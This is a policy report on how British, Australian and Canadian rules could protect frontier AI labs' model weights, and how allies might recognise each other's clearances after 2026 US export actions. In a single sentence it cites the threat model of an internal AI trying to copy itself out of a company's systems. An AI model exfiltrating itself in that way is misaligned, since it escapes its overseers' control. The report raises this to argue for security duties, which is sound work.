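All three labs have signed memoranda with the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). Under DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025), Anthropic continues its research with the AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests frontier models for dangerous abilities. DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025) is more relevant to defence because it allows for joint projects in "justice, defence and security". It also allows for a new program to share technical information with AISI.

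The most specific promise is in DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025), which lasts 36 months and gives the AI Security Institute (AISI) priority technical access to the lab's frontier models. A companion agreement covers shared data and joint publications, according to AISI's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind*.

All three memoranda are voluntary and not legally binding, and events in 2026 tested them. In June, White House officials signalled that Britain had "zero chance" of an exemption from American restrictions on Anthropic's most advanced models (Koopman (2026), in *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban*). In September, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from British testers until American officials had checked them (Stan (2026), in *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models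 before release*). Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to AISI, raising fears in Britain that Washington would become the only reviewer (Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*).

The British government announced on 12 October that AISI would keep its early access after all. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Bloomberg that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

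The labs also do paid government work. On the civil side, DSIT chose Anthropic to help build an assistant for GOV.UK, the government's public website. The clearest defence example is Google Cloud's £400 million contract to provide the Ministry of Defence with a secure cloud platform that includes Google's AI tools (Google Cloud, 2025).

### Who would sponsor the London office

Suppose an American lab owns a London company with 300 staff. The lab trains its models in American data centres and rents space in a British one to serve British customers. The steps below are inferences from the rules on Facility Security Clearances (FSCs). British clearances are secret, so no public decision shows how the Industry Security Assurance Centre (ISAC) would treat a real lab.

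Neither a memorandum with DSIT nor testing by AISI would give the lab a reason to hold classified material. In testing, the lab gives a government body access to the lab's own property. However, AISI might have classified findings about how a model could help someone build a weapon, and want the lab's engineers to fix the problem. DSIT would then have grounds to sponsor a clearance, but only if the engineers had to keep the findings at their office rather than read them in a government building.

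The Ministry of Defence is a more likely sponsor. Its July 2026 notice, *Programme Frontier*, describes plans to spend roughly £100 million on frontier AI. The first contracts, worth about £8 million, would buy tools to reduce the ministry's cyber risk. Prior defence experience is not mandatory for bidders.

But the ministry wants tools that its own staff can use, within months, in the centres that monitor its networks. The lab would not hold any classified material if its model were installed there. The ministry will also consider products that run on live defence data in a separate test environment. The lab would need an FSC if it hosted that environment and the data was SECRET.

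Foreign ownership could count against the lab's bids before ISAC assessed the company. Under the ministry's draft criteria, products that depend on services hosted or controlled outside the UK may score lower, and bidders should offer a plan for moving to British control. CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* describes a March 2026 directive for departments to prioritise British AI suppliers. On 2 December, the Cabinet Office's *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs* (2026) announced the first two winners of a scheme for British AI companies.

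An American lab is still eligible for this work. The UK government's *Guidance to Procurement Policy Note 025* (2026) names AI as one of four critical sectors, in which departments should consider whether national security justifies an exemption from the normal purchasing rules. It also says that suppliers from close trading partners are expected to remain important. The lab's best argument would probably be that no British company could supply an equally capable model.

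The lab could also find a sponsor outside the British government. A cleared defence contractor could bring it in as a subcontractor, or the US government could ask Britain to clear the London office. DefenseScoop (2026) reported in May that eight companies, including OpenAI and Google, had agreed to put their AI on the Pentagon's classified networks. If that work needed researchers in London, the Pentagon would have a reason to ask for that clearance.

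Timing may be a problem for an uncleared lab. According to CSIS, the Ministry of Defence now buys software and AI through a three-month fast-track process. The lab's site must be cleared before the ministry signs the contract, and three months is not long to alter an office and vet a team. During bidding, the lab could borrow a room at a site that already has approval, which is where the ministry prefers bidders to keep classified material.

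### What counts as the site when the model is in the cloud

An FSC covers one address, while a lab's work may pass through an office in London and data centres in several countries. The approvals the lab needed would therefore depend on where it kept the classified material. The table applies the British rules to five arrangements.

| Arrangement | Approvals the lab would probably need |
|---|---|
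| SECRET data stays on the ministry's own network | Vetting for staff, but no FSC |
| SECRET data is on isolated machines in the London office | An FSC for the office |
| SECRET data is in a cloud company's British data centre | An FSC for the data centre, and permission to subcontract |
| SECRET data is in an American data centre | Permission to release it abroad, and American confirmation that the site is cleared |
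| London staff connect to commercial weights in America | None, because nothing is classified |

In the third arrangement, the cloud company would normally hold the clearance for the data centre, since it runs the building. The lab would have to confine its classified work to particular rooms and machines there, although commercial cloud services often move work between buildings. If staff viewed the classified data in the London office, ISAC would probably want that office cleared too.

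The fifth arrangement may be closest to how the London office already works. A researcher there might have permission to download a frontier model from a server in Virginia, which would make her laptop a very attractive target. That risk would not make the lab eligible for an FSC.

A lab with its own British data centre could control more of a classified project itself. But RTÉ reported in 2026 that OpenAI was pausing its main data centre project in Britain. Labs without such sites will probably have to rely on cloud companies for large classified projects.

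### The board, the staff and the parent's engineers

The supplier must be registered with Companies House, as the lab's London company would be. The lab should make sure that this company signs the contract. DSIT's memorandum with Google DeepMind names Google LLC of California as the other party, which is harmless in a voluntary agreement but would complicate a clearance.

The board rule should be easy to meet. A London company with two American directors could add two British nationals living in the UK and make one of them chair. ISAC would then assess the American parent and its investors.

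Vetting should not stop a small project either, because 68 of the 100 people in the invented London team described earlier could apply immediately for SECRET work open to any nationality.

The parent's control of the computers would probably be harder to deal with. A central IT team in California that could install software on every machine could reach the SECRET project without entering the London office. The Ministry of Defence's policy lists "system and hardware engineers" among the visitors whom a cleared site must control, and an adviser would presumably treat remote access the same way. The London project would need its own network, with vetted administrators whom the parent could not overrule.

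### A cleared enclave inside an uncleared lab

The easiest way to meet these requirements is to get security clearance for only a small part of the office: a few rooms, some isolated machines and a named group of staff. The rest of the office could carry on as before. The nearest public example is the Google Cloud contract, though it covers a platform rather than a lab's office. Google is supplying an air-gapped system, which has no connection to outside networks, and is hiring a dedicated UK team to manage it. The ministry's data stays in the UK under the ministry's control.

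An AI lab could copy a finished model onto the enclave's isolated machines, where vetted staff would run it on SECRET data or train it further. When the lab released a better model, staff would carry the new weights in. Nothing would go back out without approval, so the lab could not use what the model learned from the SECRET data to improve its commercial products. The enclave's model would tend to fall behind the commercial one, because each update would have to pass security checks.

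The enclave does little to protect the lab's original weights, which remain on ordinary servers outside it. It might even slightly increase the risk of theft by creating another copy, though a well-guarded copy is unlikely to be the easiest target.

Clearing the whole lab would protect both copies, but current policy offers no way to do it, however much the lab is willing to spend. Each site must have a legitimate reason to hold classified material, and an American data centre full of commercial models has no such reason to hold British classified material. ISAC could not inspect that data centre anyway. The government would have to classify the commercial model itself, and it is unclear on what basis it could do so for a product the lab developed with its own money in another country.

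The lab could not publicise the enclave's clearance either. Google announced its £400 million contract, so defence work itself need not be secret, but it did not say in the announcement whether any Google site has an FSC. The ban may help a lab's customers, who might otherwise assume that the clearance covered the model they were using.

### Other British powers over a lab's own models

The government has a few other ways to influence how a lab protects its commercial weights. One is a final order under the National Security and Investment Act, but ministers can make one only when there is a deal that the Act covers. A foreign lab that opens its own London office has not made such a deal. The Act doesn't cover Google's purchase of DeepMind either, because it applies only to deals completed since 12 November 2020. If an American lab bought a British AI company, ministers could attach security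 conditions to that company's models, but probably not to unrelated models in California.

The government can also offer advice. The National Protective Security Authority (NPSA), part of MI5, advises companies on physical security and on risks from their own staff. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, advises them on computer security. Together they publish *Secure Innovation*, guidance for technology companies that foreign states might target. In 2023 the NCSC and its American counterpart also led work on international guidelines for building AI systems securely.

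Unlike an FSC, advice can cover any model and needs no sponsor or classified contract. A London lab could ask NPSA how to spot an employee working for a foreign government, and apply the answer to all its researchers. But neither body can punish a lab for ignoring general advice. Depending on a lab's cooperation is also risky, as AISI found in September, because a request from the lab's home government can outweigh one from London.

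The UK government's *Secure AI infrastructure* (2026), a call for technical information published in January, lists the theft of model weights among the threats to AI systems, along with damage by autonomous AI agents that a company has deployed itself. It does not impose any duties.

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, as the government introduced it in November 2025, would extend the UK's existing rules for essential services to data centres and large managed IT providers. It would also let regulators designate critical suppliers, and let ministers give regulated firms binding directions for national security reasons.

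The bill as introduced does not list AI labs separately. A lab might fall within it by running a large British data centre, or if its models became so important to hospitals or power companies that a regulator designated it as a critical supplier. Even then, the bill would be an imperfect fit for the theft of model weights, because the test for a critical supplier is mainly whether an incident would disrupt essential services. If a thief copied a model's weights, the lab's customers could go on using the model without noticing.

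A ministerial direction would be more promising, because it could in principle address espionage directly. But the lab would first have to be a regulated firm, and a direction to its London company might not reach servers that its parent runs in America.

### List N: security duties by statute

The security system for civil nuclear power applies more directly to private property. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) oversees it under the Nuclear Industries Security Regulations 2003. Supply-chain firms that ONR has approved to hold sensitive nuclear information are known as List N, the industry's counterpart to List X.

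The law defines sensitive nuclear information largely by its subject, so information about enriching uranium is included whether a government or a private company produced it. The regulations require firms that hold such information to maintain the security needed to minimise the risk of theft or unauthorised disclosure. ONR can inspect these firms and give them directions, and breaking the rules can be a criminal offence. These duties do not depend on the terms of a government contract.

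Foreign ownership does not remove the duties either. EDF, which the French state owns, runs Britain's operating nuclear power stations and must satisfy ONR that they are secure. An American lab could hardly argue that a similar law for AI would be unworkable just because its parent company is foreign.

An AI version would need a legal definition of what to protect, perhaps the weights of models above a certain capability level and some of the methods used to train them. Anyone who held these in Britain would have to follow a security plan that a regulator had approved. The duty could begin during development, before the lab had sold the model to anyone. Neither AISI nor the NCSC is set up as this kind of regulator, so Parliament would have to give one of them new powers or create another body.

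Unlike a nuclear operator, which cannot move a power station to avoid an inspection, a lab could keep its weights outside the UK and serve its British customers from Ireland. Parliament could respond by extending the rules to anyone in Britain who controls weights stored abroad. That would include the London researcher with permission to download a model from Virginia, but the regulator would still struggle to inspect the server there.

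Definitions would also be harder to maintain. The basic physics of uranium enrichment has not changed since 2003, but a capability that distinguishes frontier models this year may be common in small models two years later. The regulator would have to revise its threshold often or it would end up supervising hundreds of ordinary software companies.

### The same lab in Sydney and Toronto

If the lab applied from Sydney or Toronto instead, it would avoid several of the British obstacles but face others. The table lists the main changes.

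| | Sydney | Toronto |
|---|---|---|
| Getting started | The lab can apply for Entry-level membership by itself | The lab needs a suitable bid or contract |
| Main staffing problem | Foreign researchers need a waiver to hold any clearance | Foreign researchers need records from each country where they have lived |
| American parent | A body of Australian citizens must agree to the annual security report | The parent must have its own clearance or accept exclusion |
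| Government data in an American data centre | Apparently prohibited | Possible with permission |
| Telling customers | Possible with permission to use the program's branding | No advertising, though the clearance is not a secret |
| Commercial weights | Generally outside the program | Outside the program, unless they are controlled goods |

Sydney would be the easiest place to begin because the lab could join the Defence Industry Security Program (DISP) without a sponsor. The lab would also mostly avoid the British problem of having to keep its clearance secret, though customers might overestimate what an Entry-level membership shows.

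The waivers would make it hard for the lab to keep its usual team together in Australia. The rule on where firms may process Defence data would also push the lab towards an Australian enclave from the start, even for some unclassified work.

The British and Australian AI institutes will share information on AI risks and how to test for them, under an agreement described in the Australian Government's *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026). The agreement is separate from DISP, so a good result in an AISI test would not help the lab become a DISP member.

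In Toronto, the main difference would be the rule on parent companies. A lab whose parent already had an American facility clearance might meet the rule fairly easily, if Canadian officials accepted that clearance. Otherwise the lab would need the same separate network as in London, backed by a board resolution.

Canada also has the closest equivalent to List N that could cover AI without a new Act, because the cabinet might be able to add the weights of certain frontier models to the Controlled Goods List. Some developers publish their weights, so a badly worded entry could require every Canadian student who has downloaded a copy to register. Exempting published weights would prevent this.

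### The case for imposing security duties, and the case against

Advocates of binding duties for labs mostly write about the United States. Nevo calls for a national sprint to secure AI systems, because AI is spreading through the American economy, defence and critical infrastructure. He adds that AI models will increasingly help attackers with fewer resources, so a lab cannot assume that only a few intelligence services can break in.

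attacksurfaceai, in *Closing the AI Security Gap*, argues that labs' security has not kept up with the models they use internally. Someone might steal such a model before the public knows it exists. The model might also become an insider threat itself, by trying to copy itself out of the company's systems. This is a good argument for a duty based on possession, as with List N, because a contract or a public release may come too late.

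The commentary in War on the Rocks argues that openness cannot deal with the danger of China obtaining the most advanced AI through theft, although its author has written at length about the harm done by excessive government secrecy. He points to persistent Chinese attempts to take intellectual property from leading technology firms.

RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* objects to national security taking over decisions about frontier AI. It argues that the question of who may use these models is moving out of open politics as labs and governments settle access case by case. The objection is especially strong against FSCs, because the public cannot find out who has one or why officials refused one. It is weaker against a statute like the nuclear regulations, which Parliament can debate and amend.

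A more practical objection is that security requirements would cost companies money and could affect where they locate. According to City AM, British officials tried to attract Anthropic after its relations with the American government became tense. Ministers who want the company to fill an 800-person office may be reluctant to impose criminal penalties and compulsory vetting on it. Smaller companies could suffer more, because a start-up would find it harder than OpenAI to pay for a security department. *US AI giants are flocking to London. Here's why* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the expansion of the American labs is already squeezing local start-ups. A threshold that covered only the most capable models would address much of the problem for start-ups, since few of them train such models.

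Saran (2026), in *US Anthropic restrictions dent UK tech sovereignty ambition*, argues that Britain cannot rely on its allies for AI and should fix start-up funding and build more of the technology itself. Better security for an American model would not have helped AISI in September, when access depended on a decision in Washington. But better security and more domestic development are not really alternatives, because a British-owned lab would also need protection from spies.

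How much a British duty would achieve depends on what the labs keep in Britain. If they store frontier weights in British data centres, a regulator could inspect the machines and order improvements. With the weights in America, it could mainly supervise London staff, their laptops and what they know about training methods. That would still help, because a rival could learn a good deal from one well-informed researcher, but the most valuable files would be outside the regulator's reach.

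## How allied governments could recognise each other's clearance of AI labs

The US government could stop an American lab from sharing its best models with its London office, even if British officials had cleared that office as thoroughly as any defence contractor's site. Most frontier developers are American, so American export rules can apply to their models wherever their researchers work. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used those rules against Anthropic with almost no warning.

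### What Washington did in 2026

On 12 June the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote to Anthropic about its new Mythos and Fable models. The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to them, including its own foreign employees in the United States (Mayer Brown, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*, 2026). An American company had reportedly warned officials that users could bypass the models' safeguards and get help with hacking. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from Americans at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone.

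Two weeks later, Lutnick dropped the Mythos 5 requirement for Anthropic's foreign staff, and for organisations named in an annex to a second letter "and their foreign national employees" (Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026)). On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models (quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). DW reports that Anthropic had first agreed to several conditions, including looking for security risks and dealing with them.

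The licence requirement has therefore gone, but the legal argument behind it is still unsettled. Mayer Brown says the department had never before treated an AI model itself as controlled technology. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 the department had also advised that using cloud software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. A bill in Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that it may not have that power now. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued over the June letter, but because the letter has been withdrawn, a court may never decide the question.

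The department has often used private letters of this kind to restrict chip sales to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. It had not previously used one to cover all foreign nationals worldwide. Nothing obvious would prevent another such letter, and a lab would probably comply with it before contesting it, as Anthropic did.

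US policy on sharing models with foreign governments is even less clear. A June executive order set up a voluntary government review of new models that lasts up to 30 days (HSF Kramer (2026)). The White House has not published the details. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), labs are supposed to keep a model in a high-security environment during the review and log who uses it, but people briefed on the framework did not know whether a foreign government could be a "trusted partner" with early access. In October, Conner (2026) still listed this question as unresolved in *The Many Open Questions*.

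The order expressly rules out mandatory licensing, but the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that labs now need government approval anyway. It cites OpenAI, which limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request two weeks after the first Anthropic letter, and released the model widely only after officials agreed.

Britain's AISI depends on the same informal arrangements. Stan (2026) reports in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* that the September request to keep new models from AISI's testers came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior official said the White House wanted to make sure American systems were secure before labs shared the models with partners. By October the administration had dropped the request, according to a Telegraph report cited in *US reverses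 course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026).

An American lab can therefore generally share its commercial weights with its London office and let AISI test its models today. Neither arrangement is based on a published American commitment.

### What officials and researchers have proposed

The most concrete official plan is between Britain and Canada, and does not involve the United States. In October 2026 the two countries agreed to work on compatible AI security standards "to enable recognition", according to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026). They will also share sensitive reports through Five Eyes channels, and explore staff exchanges and coordinated testing. The announcement does not specify what the standards will cover or whether either country must accept the other's audits.

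RUSI calls for shared benchmarks and procedures for deciding who gets access to frontier models, how and when. It argues that without them each lab has to negotiate with governments alone, which makes the lab easier to pressure. Omran Sharaf, a foreign ministry official from the United Arab Emirates, wants trusted partners to help design the controls so that countries apply similar standards (Axios, *Trump puts allies on notice*, 2026). G7 leaders discussed a "trusted partners" scheme in June, according to iTnews' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*, but RUSI saw no conclusive result from the summit.

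These proposals leave most practical details open. The three designs in the table are inferences from existing law, and no government has adopted any of them for AI labs.

| | Security agreements | Authorised-user list | Common standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Existing bilateral agreements, plus a power to classify or designate private weights | An export control on weights, with an exemption for listed users | A new agreement to accept one another's audits |
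| What governments exchange | Confirmation that people and sites have clearance | Names of approved organisations | Certificates and audit reports |
| Who inspects | The government of the country where the site is | The user's own government, with American review | Accredited auditors |
| After a breach | Investigation and possible prosecution; sharing may stop | Removal from the list and export penalties | Loss of the certificate and a warning to other governments |

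To compare them, suppose an American lab keeps its newest model in Virginia. A British researcher in its London office needs access to the weights, and AISI wants to test the model before release.

### Security agreements for designated weights

Bilateral security agreements cover only classified material. American officials can normally classify information only if the government owns it, controls it or had someone produce it, so a lab's privately trained weights would not usually qualify. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 makes an exception for nuclear weapons by restricting information about their design even if a private person produced it, and a 1958 agreement allows the United States to share some of this information with Britain. Congress would probably have to pass a similar law for weights.

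Britain might need less new law, because its Facility Security Clearances already cover foreign classified material. If the United States designated the weights as SECRET, it could ask Britain to clear the London office. That request would solve the sponsorship problem that keeps a lab's commercial models out of the British program.

The researcher would need a Security Check, which British officials would confirm to the Americans. She would also have to work in an approved room over an approved connection. British inspectors would check the room, and American inspectors would check the data centre in Virginia. Current British rules on other countries' secrets would prevent her German colleague from joining her. In the hypothetical London team of 100 described earlier, only 34 people could begin vetting immediately.

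This design might make it harder for AISI to get access, because the lab would need Washington's permission for the tests. In September a lab could legally have ignored the White House's request, but under this design the US government could refuse permission. Before agreeing to this design, Britain would be wise to ask for a promise of access within a fixed number of days.

If someone stole the weights through the London office, British officials would investigate and report to the US government, and might prosecute. The United States could withhold later models, but neither government could recover a copy that had already reached a foreign intelligence service.

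Designation would also have to let the lab sell its product. A government could designate the weight files and leave the model's answers unclassified, although people can sometimes extract information about a model from its answers. Even then, the burden on staff is heavy enough that governments would probably use this design only for a few very dangerous models.

### An authorised-user list for weights

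A list like the AUKUS one would matter for commercial AI only if the Commerce Department first imposed a lasting control on model weights. Mayer Brown suggests that the department could identify which technical features of a model cause concern, then publish a control in an existing category for newly restricted technology. Officials could then exempt approved users.

The annex to the second June letter is the nearest precedent. It exempted whole organisations and their foreign staff, so each person did not need a separate licence, but the approved organisations were American. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) notes that the original ban had also cut off cyber defenders in partner countries, so the list restored access for American organisations first.

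Under rules like those of AUKUS, the lab's London company would have to enrol in its own name, and both governments would review it. The researcher could then use the weights without a licence. Her German colleague could too if the list followed the June letter, but not if it followed the AUKUS rule for classified items. AISI would qualify without enrolling, as national government bodies do under AUKUS.

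The list should also distinguish between asking a model questions, running experiments on the lab's servers and downloading the weights. The June letter restricted even ordinary remote use. A better rule might give most enrolled staff access on the lab's servers and require extra approval to download the weights. AISI could do much of its testing on those servers, though RUSI found that outside evaluators need deeper access as models become more sophisticated.

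After a breach, the department could remove the London company from the list and impose export penalties. It could also remove a company for reasons that had nothing to do with security, unless the governments agreed in advance on the grounds for removal and a right of appeal. Approval would show only that the company had passed a review, perhaps years earlier, so someone would still have to check how it protected the weights from day to day.

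### A common standard and shared audits

The third design would cover that gap. Governments would agree on one security standard for labs, have accredited auditors check each site, and accept certificates issued in the other countries. The Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement is a partial precedent. Under it, the United States, Britain, Australia, Canada and many other countries accept one another's security tests of IT products. Members are generally required to accept only tests at fairly basic levels, and governments would probably be at least as cautious about frontier weights.

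Some of what mutual recognition would need already exists. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that leading American labs and President Trump signed an accord on internal controls and independent external auditors on 29 September. California passed laws that month to certify independent AI evaluators and register AI auditors. The draft SL5 standard sets out detailed protections for model weights. An American auditor working to that standard could in principle produce a report that British officials would find useful, but no agreement yet obliges them to rely on it.

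In the test case, one audit would cover the data centre in Virginia and another would cover the London office. The researcher and her German colleague could both have access if they met the standard's rules on staff. Those rules would be difficult to write because private auditors, like employers, cannot search intelligence records. The governments might have to run the background checks themselves. AISI should pass an audit too, since protecting a lab's weights would achieve little if the lab then lent them to a less secure tester.

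A certificate would not override export law. If the Commerce Department sent another letter like the one in June, the researcher could lose access the same day, even if both sites had done well in their audits. The standard would therefore work better as a condition for joining an authorised-user list than as a replacement for one.

It would not have prevented September's dispute over AISI either. The White House said it wanted time to secure American systems, and AISI's own security does not affect how long that takes. A timetable would help more. For example, the two governments could agree that AISI receives a model when the American review begins, or no later than the thirtieth day of the review.

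If an audited lab's weights were stolen, the auditor could suspend its certificate and warn the other governments. But the lab could carry on without the certificate unless a law or contract required it. A duty to report thefts quickly would also need legal force, because a lab has commercial reasons to keep a theft secret.

### Objections and replies

All three designs leave Britain, Australia and Canada more dependent on the United States than it is on them. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* argues that Washington made Anthropic do to allies what it insists no vendor should be able to do to the United States. In April, Britain's signals intelligence officials said they could use an earlier Mythos model through AISI (Axios *Scoop*, 2026), so an interruption in access could affect national defence as well as research.

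Allies could ask for notice periods and consultation before any cut-off, and the American reversal in October suggests that the US government sometimes reconsiders its decisions. But a US president who saw an emergency would probably act before consulting allies, whatever the agreement required. An ally would be fully protected only if it controlled a capable model of its own. RUSI reports that a group of British companies, including BAE Systems, plans to build one. Recognition would still be useful in the meantime, because without it allies would be just as dependent but have no agreed rules.

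Vetting standards differ as well, most obviously on citizenship. Governments already accept these differences when they share classified documents, but model weights are a harder case because a single stolen copy exposes the whole model. The weights would therefore be only as secure as the least secure office holding a copy. The best solution is again to keep the weights in few places and limit who can copy them, so that the partners need to agree on strict vetting only for the people with that access.

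Other allies may resent being left out. Canada is outside AUKUS, and The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) does not list it as a member of Pax Silica, an American-led group for securing AI supply chains that includes Britain and Australia. Saif Khan, a former Commerce Department adviser, expects much of the world to lean towards Chinese open-weight models if American ones seem unreliable (Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026)). A common standard is the best way to avoid excluding allies, since any country could join once its auditors and labs met published criteria. An authorised-user list could start with a few countries and add others, but that might be slow, as Canada's exclusion from the AUKUS exemption shows.

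Graylin and Rosenwasser go further and argue that export controls cannot stop frontier AI from spreading. If they are right, a list would only delay rivals. The delay might still be worthwhile while defenders fix the software flaws a new model can find, but it would be a weak reason to exclude allied researchers for years.

Recognition could also entrench the largest labs. RUSI points out that trusted-partner status may be commercially valuable, and a company with hundreds of lawyers and security staff will get it more easily. A start-up that could not afford an audit might lose customers to a larger lab even if its own models posed little danger. A high capability threshold would again spare most start-ups, and governments could publish the criteria for approval. They could also let a small developer keep its weights in a data centre that had already passed. This would save the developer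 money but make it more dependent on a cloud company that may own a competing lab.
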